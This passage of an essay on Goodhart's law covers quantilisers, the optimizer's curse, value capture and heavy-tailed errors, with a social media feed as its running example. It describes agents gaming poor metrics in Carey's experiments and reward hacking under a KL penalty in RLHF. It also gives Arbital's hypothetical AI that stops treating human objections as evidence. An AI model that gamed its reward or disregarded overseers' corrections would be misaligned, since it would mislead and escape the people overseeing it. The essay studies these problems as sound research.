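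Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisers as a more exact version of the idea. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by the metric and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the options in that distribution.

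This allows a guarantee about harms that nobody has identified. Let P(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. An option in the top fraction q has Q(a) = P(a)/q, because the quantiliser shares out all the probability within that fraction. An option below it has Q(a) = 0. (An option that straddles the cut-off falls somewhere in between.) So Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, which may be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives:

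expected cost of quantiliser = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)·c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost of trusted distribution

The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

Suppose that the company's staff have proposed 1,000 feeds. One of them would do 1,000 units of harm that minutes don't measure, and the rest would do no such harm. Choosing a feed at random, with equal odds, would do an expected 1 unit of harm. In the worst case, the harmful feed also has the highest score.

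| Rule | Benefit the metric promises | Chance of the harmful feed | Expected cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| q = 0.1 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| q = 0.01 | 25 | 1 in 10 | 100 | −75 |
| Maximise | 26 | certain | 1,000 | −974 |

Here q = 0.1 does best because the top 10% of feeds offer most of the predicted benefit, while the possible harm keeps growing as q shrinks. If the predicted benefit had hardly varied between feeds, choosing at random from all of them would have been better.

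Quantilising is also the best way to use the metric within this limit. A rule can make each option at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, a maximum probability of P(a)/q, because all the hidden harm could fall on any option that exceeds this. A quantiliser gets the highest average score by giving the top-ranked options their maximum until no probability is left. Best-of-10 has the same worst-case limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.1, since it makes no option more than ten times as likely, but its choice averages about the 91st percentile of the ranking, compared with the 95th for the quantiliser.

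### Where the bound helps

The bound only compares the quantiliser with the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe. But if a tenth of the apples are rotten and those score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will always pick a rotten one. That is ten times the original risk, the most the bound allows. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. They worry that people will keep lowering q because performance seems to improve each time, until it fails, possibly without warning.

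Repeated choices weaken the guarantee when the harm comes from a combination of options. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes two separate choices, it can make a particular pair of options 100 times as likely as before, and with three choices the factor is 1,000. If the harms simply add up, the total is still at most ten times the original. But a hundred angry posts in a row may do harm even if one does not, so a feed that quantilises each post separately has no useful bound on that kind of harm. To get one, the company would have to quantilise over whole feeds.

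The best method also depends on which way the metric can be wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee if options can be much worse than the metric suggests but not much better. If the hidden losses have a limit and the hidden gains don't, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitating gives any guarantee. In a companion post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey thinks the last case fits fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects are hard to trace. Carey also thinks it is still unclear whether quantilising suits any important real task.

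Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, giving the agents human demonstrations and a deliberately poor metric.

- In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finishing line, but the metric rewarded it for being further to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot had to move forward without falling, but the metric rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the metric was the game's own score, and Carey wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers.

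In all three tasks, the agents that maximised the metric scored well on it and badly on the true objective. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better than these agents every time, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. The experiments are therefore good evidence against maximising these metrics, but only Hopper gives much reason to use them at all. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

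### Is knowing that the metric is a proxy enough?

The colleague's argument starts from the fact that the metric is imperfect. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that this fact alone gives an agent no reason to optimise less hard. If the metric is as likely to understate the value of any plan as to overstate it by the same amount, the possible errors cancel out, and the plan with the highest score is still the best choice.

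His example is a factory that wants to make nails and counts straight pieces of metal. Suppose it has three plans, with these outputs in thousands:

| Plan | Pieces of metal | Nails if the count overstates | Nails if it understates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expand moderately | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Maximise the count | 100 | 2 | 198 | 100 |

If both kinds of error are equally likely, the factory should maximise the count. That seems absurd because anyone who knows about factories expects the count to overstate, and would never believe that a factory produces more nails than pieces of metal. Armstrong argues that this expectation is further knowledge. If the agent also knows that maximising the count would be worse than carrying on as usual, it can rule out the case where the count understates, and should expand moderately and make 30,000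 nails.

One such fact helps only a little. A reader replied that the agent may find a different plan that scores nearly as high and is nearly as bad, and Armstrong agrees that the agent would need other information to settle on a good goal. Knowing how the goal is structured could help. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers a gambler who doesn't know which of several slot machines pays out and never sees the winnings. The gambler can do no better than to keep playing the machine most likely to pay. But if the goal has several parts, and each matters less the more of it there is, an agent does better to provide some of each.

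This suggests that the mistake is instead to leave out part of what one knows. Armstrong had claimed in an earlier post that an agent would no longer have a Goodhart problem if it properly accounted for all its uncertainty about the goal. It could list the possible goals, give each a probability and maximise their probability-weighted average as hard as possible.

Abram Demski disputes this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A weighted average of slightly wrong goals is another slightly wrong goal, and he sees no reason to expect good results from optimising it without limit. Averaging does encourage an agent to hedge, but only weakly. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.6 between them. A plan that scores −10 on the true goal and +10 on each of the others averages +2, so the agent will prefer it to a plan that scores +1 on every goal. The true goal may also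 be missing from the list, or may not exist. Demski thinks an agent can largely deal with regressional error by checking its past estimates against results and correcting any consistent bias, but this won't help with extreme options that it has rarely or never seen. He finds quantilisers appealing because they allow more optimisation as people become more certain of the goal.

Armstrong replied that the list has to be large enough to contain the true goal, and that the worst case assumes a goal that trades off smoothly against others. If losing one essential thing would be a disaster by the true goal, the average will reflect that and the agent will usually protect that thing. Demski accepted that some further assumptions are needed but wasn't sure these were the right ones. They seem to agree that more information about the goal reduces the problem, but not that it could remove the problem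 entirely.

*AISC team report* (2023), from a later project on milder forms of optimisation, takes Demski's side on the practical question. It accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs would choose as well as its knowledge allowed. But it argues that nobody can supply those beliefs, because the best-scoring actions tend to be very unlike anything the designers have data on, and exact calculation may be impossible. If so, a limit on optimisation is a crude substitute for uncertainty that people can't write down. That is a good reason for the company to set a limit, but it means the underlying fault is ignorance.

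### What restraint costs

Stopping in time requires some information about the goal, which Neth concedes is hard to get. If harm takes six months to appear and the company pushes its feed further every month, it will have gone six steps too far by the time the survey results first fall. The results may also fall because of a recession, or stay steady because something else has improved people's lives. The company can largely separate the feed's effects from these other causes by leaving a random group of users on the old feed and comparing the two groups. This doesn't remove the delay, and it misses any harm that reaches both groups, such as a more hostile public debate.

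The panel's score is also a metric. Going back to whichever of seven monthly feeds scored highest optimises that metric roughly as hard as best-of-7 sampling would, or by about 1 nat. That is usually too little to do damage, but the pressure grows if the company tries hundreds of feeds and keeps the one the panel scores highest. Quantilisers don't require anyone to monitor the goal during optimisation, but only if somebody already knows that the trusted distribution is reasonably safe.

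Moderation also gives up gains where the metric is good, because the cap that makes a rare disaster less likely makes a rare success less likely too. Suppose that one feed in 1,000 would bring 1,000 units of benefit, that the rest would bring 1 unit each, and that ranking feeds by minutes puts the best one first. A maximiser gets 1,000 units, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks the exceptional feed once in a hundred tries and gets about 11 units on average. A defender of moderation can reply that the company should relax its limit as evidence for the metric builds up, and that it can reverse a missed opportunity more easily than some kinds of harm. But the right amount of restraint still depends on whether disasters or exceptional successes are more common among the top-scoring options, and knowing that the metric has errors isn't enough to tell which.

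A company that stops optimising early may lose users to competitors that don't. If it limits its feed to 40 minutes and a rival offers 90, some users will move to the rival and get the over-optimised feed anyway, so the company will have lost revenue without protecting them. This is less of a problem for companies that sell subscriptions, whose customers may leave a product they regret using, than for those that sell advertising by the minute. Competition also doesn't show that maximising is good for users, since a company can have a strong commercial reason to continue after they stop benefiting. In that case, the company could afford to stop only if its rivals agreed to stop too or a rule bound them all.

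## The view that no fixed metric can stand for the goal

In the three-feed example, feed C kept people for 90 minutes a day and brought them 10 units of benefit. The employee who blames the metric needs the benefit figure to show that minutes overstate C's value, and the colleague who blames the optimising needs it to show that the company went too far. Neither asks where that figure came from. Armstrong also assumes that a true objective exists in *All I know is Goodhart*. Other writers doubt that there is always a true figure, or that it stays the same while people use the metric.

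### Recursive Goodhart

Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist*, shared an argument by the blogger of that name with LessWrong readers. Anyone trying to explain to a doubter why it is bad to be affected by Goodhart's law has to say at some point that the results are worse. That requires a standard for judging results, and nostalgebraist thinks any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own when examined closely. A formal example doesn't remove this difficulty. Alice may win more money with cautious rules of thumb than Bob does by computing the best plan under his model of the world, but Bob's plan is worse only if money is the true target.

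Demski, who took part in the discussion, explains that the problem is recursive because people who write down a "true goal" next to a proxy have probably written down two proxies, one better than the other. The company could check minutes against how satisfied users say they are that evening, and check those answers against what they think a year later. But a year of using the app may have changed what they like, so the later answers need checking too.

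One reader, Brendan Long, objected that a goal can be impossible to measure and still be well defined. If he donates to a charity that promises to reduce the official count of COVID-19 cases, it could spend his donation on bribing people not to report them. He wants fewer actual cases, achieved by means he would accept. Kaj_Sotala replied that this goal is probably a means to another, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for is likely to reach one that isn't well defined.

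Long is at least partly right. There could still be a goal even if every standard anyone has written down is flawed, and Demski grants that the post leaves out a step. The employee who blames the metric could accept the whole argument and keep looking for better proxies. She would have a problem only if there were nothing definite for those proxies to approximate.

### Goals that move or conflict

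Demski offers one way this could happen. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he says he thinks an agent can have preferences, and act sensibly on them, without a fixed function that scores every outcome. (He calls this position conservative because it stays close to standard expected utility theory.) The agent can still write down a function that roughly matches its preferences. But if its preferences later change and it keeps using the old function, it runs a risk much like the one Goodhart's law describes.

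Suppose a user tells the company in January that he wants mostly football, and the company builds his feed on that. In June he has a baby and would rather hear from friends with children. The metric was accurate when the company wrote it and nobody gamed it, but it went out of date, and optimising it less would not have changed what he wanted. Even if the true goal was always to give him whatever he wants at the time, the company would still have to keep asking him what that is.

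Manheim, in the same discussion, denies that people's desires are coherent. His example is a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. Whatever the child buys, they will later throw a tantrum about not having bought something else, and no metric for choosing would prevent it. Manheim doesn't count this as Goodhart's law, because the problem exists before anyone chooses a metric. Another participant suggested that people's goals might exist but be enormously complicated, with millions of terms. Demski answered that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because some set of values would justify any series of actions.

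The problem is clearer for groups. Manheim cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. To see the kind of difficulty involved, suppose a third of users rank three feeds in the order X, Y, Z, another third in the order Y, Z, X, and the rest in the order Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Any metric that gives each feed a number will fail to match at least one of these majority preferences.

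### When the metric replaces the goal

Metrics can also change what people want, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

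A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and asks herself after a few months whether she feels any better, is still judging the count by her own idea of health. But Nguyen suspects that people are often captured without noticing. An academic may say he cares about truth and understanding, while in practice he judges his articles by their citations.

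Some of Nguyen's evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, students had to find out what different schools aimed to do and think about what they wanted. Afterwards, judging by online discussions, most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake. It is hard to tell this from prudence, since employers look at the rankings too. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a better test. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, its committee warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification and attached no concrete rewards to it, yet governments became very keen to climb it, though they may have wanted the prestige.

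Value capture is hard to detect by asking the people it affects. If the two friends now want steps above all, skipping the opera was right by their current values and the residual error is zero. Users who have learnt to care about likes will tell the company in a survey that a feed is better when it brings them more likes. The staff can be captured too, if after years of meeting a target for minutes they come to define benefit as minutes.

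To call this a loss, Nguyen needs a standard other than the values people end up with. He finds one in experience. People try out a goal and learn from their boredom or engagement whether it suits them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. Then he aimed to climb elegantly, and came home restored. Someone who adopts a ready-made metric unchanged makes no such adjustment. This is an argument about well-being, so Nguyen isn't denying that some lives go better than others. But nostalgebraist could ask whether engagement is a reliable sign of a good life, since people might well find a compulsive feed engaging.

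Nguyen doubts that better metrics would cure value capture, because large organisations need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who wanted to reward his soldiers fairly would do better to give each a hide than ten acres. But only local people could say how big a hide was, while a distant official could count acres. A measure that works across a whole organisation leaves out the local detail that would make it fit a particular person.

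### Guesses about a hidden state

Davies has more limited doubts, which apply only when a metric stands in for the hidden state of a complex system, not to goals such as eliminating smallpox. Forty minutes a day could come from a contented user or a lonely one, so the company can only guess what the figure means from how people have behaved so far. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies describes targets as filters that reduce information, which makes a system manageable but is also the basic reason targets sometimes go wrong.

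In a follow-up, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies argues that managers who worry about Goodhart's law are often trying to control too much. He prefers an arrangement from the management theorist Stafford Beer, in which a manager and a team agree on what the team will produce and what resources it may use, and the team decides how to do the work. Davies thinks this avoids Goodhart's law because the manager cares about the outputs and inputs themselves, though he admits that very few managers have a team they can trust so completely. A reader added that people can count only the smallpox cases that someone has detected or reported, so testing fewer people would lower the count. The company with the feed has a worse problem, because the only output it could write into the agreement is "users are better off", which it can't observe.

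### No definite error and no definite stopping point

If the goal isn't settled, the two employees' remedies are no longer well defined. Suppose the company could perfectly measure how well its feed serves users at four levels of use, judged by three different standards, with every score on the same scale as minutes.

| Minutes a day | Enjoyment that evening | Users' verdict a year later | What users wanted when they joined |
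|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| 40 | 37 | 31 | 18 |
| 50 | 43 | 24 | 10 |
| 60 | 41 | 15 | 5 |

At 50 minutes, the residual error is 7 by the first standard, 26 by the second and 40 by the third. "Fix the metric" could therefore mean three different corrections, and "stop at the right point" could mean stopping at 50, 40 or 30 minutes. More data won't help, because the company already has perfect figures and hasn't decided which one to raise. If it averaged the three, it would still have to choose the weights.

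### Several metrics and someone to weigh them

People who doubt that there is a fixed goal tend to recommend judgement, several metrics at once and regular revision. The essay *Beware the Variable-Maximizers* argues for metrics that conflict. Utility, in the philosophical sense, includes everything people value and so is always safe to maximise. But nobody can measure it, so anyone who tries to maximise it has to use proxies such as life expectancy, which are not safe to maximise. The essay proposes giving each part of an organisation a clear target that conflicts with the others. The sales team pursues short-term revenue, the product team long-term value and the engineers reliability, and the chief executive settles the disputes. In the example above, three teams would argue for 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and someone would have to consider all three arguments.

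An executive can see that a trade-off between targets has become absurd and refuse it, whereas adding the targets together would only produce another fixed metric. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, also advise against combining several metrics into one score, and recommend adding first-hand accounts from the people affected. In one of their cases, English hospitals had targets for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. When a second measure differs that much from the first, there is good reason to investigate. Davies likewise recommends that managers who can't avoid metrics keep redundant ones, retire metrics regularly, and look more closely at a bad figure rather than impose an automatic penalty.

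Conflicting targets can also bring work to a halt. The essay quotes Dan Luu, who joined Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and heard from colleagues that its biggest risk was another global outage. Yet the vice-presidents talked only about speed, because they feared that if they also asked for reliability, people would use it as an excuse for shipping late and use speed as an excuse for poor reliability. The essay's claim that conflicting targets work better rests on its author's impression of productive organisations. Neth also warns that every proxy in a set can leave out the same thing if nobody can measure it.

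### How much realism the dispute needs

Many claims about Goodhart's law don't need a precise goal, and Neth works out what some of them do need. To show that maximising a proxy misses the best outcome, it can be enough that some state of the world is best. Showing that it leaves people worse off than at the start can require only an order of states from worse to better, even if some pairs of states are unranked. Only claims about how much people lose require a numerical scale, and even then the zero and the unit can be arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

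The three standards disagree about how to rank 30, 40 and 50 minutes in the table, but they all rank 60 below 50. The company can therefore call the step from 50 to 60 over-optimisation without choosing a standard, although it can't say how large the residual error is. This doesn't help with the users who prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because circular preferences have no best option.

People can also often tell better from worse without a formula, as Nguyen could with his climbing. This supports relying on judgement, but it counts against the claim that there is no goal. If people's comparisons are fairly consistent, a company can fit a metric to them. A professor quoted in the LessWrong discussion knew that most students prepared for exams by studying past papers. He thought this was fine, because a student clever enough to cheat a well-made exam could also have passed it honestly. Such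 an exam works even if nobody can say exactly what it means to understand the subject.

### The limits of judgement

Judgement has faults of its own. Thomas and Uminsky mention that racial and gender biases affect which patients get an accurate diagnosis, even though trained professionals make these decisions one patient at a time. Such a pattern is hard to find without counting. Davies used to ask people who supported affirmative action but opposed quotas how they could claim to care who got into university if they never measured it. He thinks a manager can rely on an overall sense of how things are going only while the system is small enough for one person to keep track of. Judgement is also hard to audit. An outsider can check whether a company kept to 40 minutes, but can hardly check whether its executive weighed everything fairly or just wanted the advertising revenue.

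Nguyen accepts that rigid, shared targets are sometimes justified despite their drawbacks. His examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, which require large numbers of people to work together. He contrasts them with fitness and music, where he sees little to gain from everyone pursuing the same thing. A social media feed resembles both kinds of case. What makes an evening online worthwhile varies from person to person, but the software has to rank posts for millions of people at once, which requires a number for each post. Since nobody can judge every ranking, people can instead decide which number to use and review that choice every few months.

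## Does selecting on a noisy metric do harm or only disappointment?

Suppose the company's metric is an estimate of how much each feed would benefit a typical user. The estimates are right on average, but some are too high and others too low. If the company picks the feed with the highest estimate, it will tend to get a good feed, but also one whose estimate was too high, so it should expect the feed to fall short of its estimate. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Whether the company should have selected less hard depends on how large the errors can get and on whether bad feeds have larger errors than good ones.

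### When the errors are normal

Let M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). An average feed has G = 0, and a feed with G = 2 is better than about 98% of the others. Suppose the company knows only that a feed scores M = m. G and the error have the same distribution, so each has the same expected share of the score. The two shares add up to m, so:

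E[G given M = m] = m/2

On average, half of any high score is error. M has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an average M of about 2.2 and an average G of about 1.1. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

| Feeds compared | Winner's M | Winner's G | Winner's error |
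|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The winner's error doubles when the company picks from 1,000 feeds instead of 10, but so does the benefit. The winner is also less likely to be worse than an average feed, which happens about 9% of the time with 10 feeds and about 0.1% of the time with 1,000. With a perfect metric, the best of 1,000 feeds would be better still, with a G of 3.2. The company therefore has a good reason to want a better metric, but no reason to use this one less.

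If the variances differ, the expected G is m multiplied by Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)). A very noisy metric makes this fraction small, which shrinks the expected gain from selection but never turns it into a loss.

A basketball coach who knows only people's heights is in much the same position. Suppose height and skill are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. People 2 standard deviations taller than average are then 1 standard deviation better at basketball on average, and people 3 standard deviations taller are 1.5 better. Many people are slightly shorter than the tallest person in town, and a few of them will be much more skilful. But the coach should still pick the tallest people, provided the relationship holds at extreme heights, because shorter people are worse on average.

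The metric does get worse as a measure. In the feeds example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 overall but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by M, and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. So Strathern's sentence is true of this case, even though harder selection keeps helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this combination benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

### The optimizer's curse

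Disappointment of this kind also occurs when people compare investments or policies. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are each worth exactly zero, and whose estimated values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage in lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

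The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option often scores highest by being better. In a 2007 correction to *The Optimizer’s Curse*, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is 1 standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of a mistake in the simulation.

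Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a view of how good options of this kind tend to be, and combines it with each estimate, giving noisier estimates less weight. This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls high estimates down towards the average. In the example of the feeds, the company halves every score, so it reads 4.6 as 2.3 and on average gets what it expects.

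But shrinking every score by half leaves them in the same order, so the company's forecast changes but it still chooses the same feed. One reader of lukeprog's post concluded that the correction mostly helps people to budget, which seems right when all the estimates are equally noisy. Forecasts still matter, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias in estimates from online experiments at Meta. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) constructs confidence intervals that account for the winner having been picked because it looked best.

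Shrinkage can change the decision if some estimates are noisier than others. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five would each bring 10 units of benefit, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five would each do 20 units of harm, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The errors are all normally distributed and average zero. Yet one of the harmful actions will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so picking the highest estimate does about 17 units of harm on average, compared with 5 from choosing at random.

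Someone who knows how noisy each estimate is can avoid this. The ten true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. If she uses a normal prior with those figures, an estimate of 100 for one of the noisy actions shrinks to about −3, while an estimate of 12 for one of the others hardly moves, so she will choose one of the good actions.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the optimizer's curse combined with Goodhart's law. The more options an agent searches for a high proxy score, the more the proxy is likely to overrate the agent's choice. According to Arbital, the Bayesian remedy assumes that the prior and the noise estimates are correct. If either has a large flaw, a wide enough search will probably find it.

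Suppose the company compares 1,000 feeds and believes that the errors in M all have a standard deviation of 1. This is true for 990 feeds, but for the other ten the standard deviation is 10. One of those ten will almost certainly win, with an M of about 15. The company will halve this and expect a benefit of 7 or 8, but only about a hundredth of the score is benefit, so the average result is about 0.2. If the company had compared only ten feeds chosen at random, it would probably have missed all the misjudged ones, and its average result would have been about 1.0. Comparing more feeds has made users worse off, even though the company was wrong about the noise in only 1% of them.

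Arbital makes a similar point about designing an AI system to be cautious where it is unsure what people value. The system becomes less cautious as it learns more about the target its designers defined, but if they defined it badly, the gap between the target and what people value remains. In Arbital's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. The system is at first unsure what that implies, so it listens to people's objections. It later scans a brain, concludes that what brains want most is heroin, and stops treating the objections as evidence.

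Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out when Goodhart's curse applies. It mentions Garrabrant's observation that with correlated normal variables, as in the basketball case, choosing the highest score is the best strategy. Later work on the tails of the error distribution identifies some of the conditions under which the curse applies.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the part far above its average. The tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise it is light. The normal distribution is light-tailed. About one draw in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, but only one in a billion is more than 6 above. Power laws are heavy-tailed. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, one draw in 1,000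 exceeds 10, and one in 8,000 still exceeds 20.

A very high M can come from a very good option, a very large error or some of both. If G and the error are both standard normal, an M of 10 most likely combines a G of about 5 with an error of about 5, because two values near 5 are much more probable than one near 10 and one near 0. If the error follows the power law instead, an M of 20 almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary option.

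The metric in the next example looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.999 between M and G. Feeds are equally likely to have any benefit between 0 and 1. The errors are independent of the benefit. Each error is at least 0.01, and the probability that it exceeds any larger value x is (0.01/x)^2.5.

| Lowest M the company accepts | Feeds that qualify | Their average G |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | All | 0.50 |
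| 0.9 | 1 in 9 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 60 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

Selection works almost perfectly up to a minimum of about 1, but raising the minimum further loses nearly all of the gain, because it removes a much larger share of the good feeds than of the bad ones. When the company raises the minimum from 1.1 to 2, feeds with G = 1 need an error of at least 1 instead of 0.1, and only one in 316 of those that qualified before still do. Feeds with G = 0 need an error of at least 2 instead of 1.1, and more than a fifth of those that qualified before still do.

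El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several combinations of goal and error. All the cases below assume that goal and error are independent and that the power laws have finite variance.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises to a plateau and stays there |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between M and G falls towards zero very slowly |
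| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the goal falls back towards its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation turns negative |

In the uniform cases, exponential error is the dividing line between the goal rising and the goal falling. Once the minimum is high enough, raising it further removes the same proportion of feeds at every level of benefit, so the mix of remaining feeds doesn't change. This is weak Goodhart, while the fall from 0.99 to 0.52 in the example is strong Goodhart.

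El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when very large errors are common enough, it can be counter-productive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. For ρ = 0.99, this means keeping at least 14%. Keeping just the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is a very rough guide. In the example, it would mean stopping at about the top 5%, although the goal is still rising there. In one of their own cases, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only when about one option in four million is kept.

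*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results about accepting only options above a threshold. Both assume that the goal is independent of the error and has a finite mean.

- If the error's distribution is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its original average as the threshold rises.
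- If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, roughly speaking, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

Even in the heavy-tailed case, where error can erase everything that selection gained, selecting on M does no worse on average than choosing at random, as long as the error is independent of the goal. An option with benefit g clears a threshold c if its error is at least c − g. Better options need a smaller error, so they are at least as likely to qualify as worse ones.

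### What a KL penalty fails to guarantee

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model on human judgements to score a language model's outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original language model, hoping to keep the outputs within the range that the reward model scores fairly accurately.

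This penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model could produce those outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the original. This would raise the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If the new model instead produced outputs scoring above a million once in every 100,000 times, the average would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the original model's rewards were standard normal, raising the average by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

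Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is a model with as high an average reward as one likes and as small a KL divergence from the original model as one likes. If the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero means that their average value is close to the original model's. The new model then earns a very high reward while being no more useful, and they call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

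The penalty fails because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. The first of these models makes some outputs ten million times as likely, but they remain rare enough to add little to the average. Best-of-n and quantilisers avoid this by limiting how much likelier any output can become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) accordingly finds that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for heavy-tailed rewards whose tails fall faster than a power law.

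The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think that if developers subtract the penalty from the reward, reward and divergence will probably both grow, possibly along with usefulness. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed level, which they expect to bring little or no gain in usefulness. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, usefulness grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. The penalty can therefore work under these conditions, but it doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, which do the most damage.

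### When bad options have larger errors

Selection can leave people worse off than a random choice if the error depends on the goal, as it does in the example of the ten actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has thicker tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Comparing the metric's average error and variance for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

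Dependence doesn't always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the metric exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately:

E[G given M > m] ≈ m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

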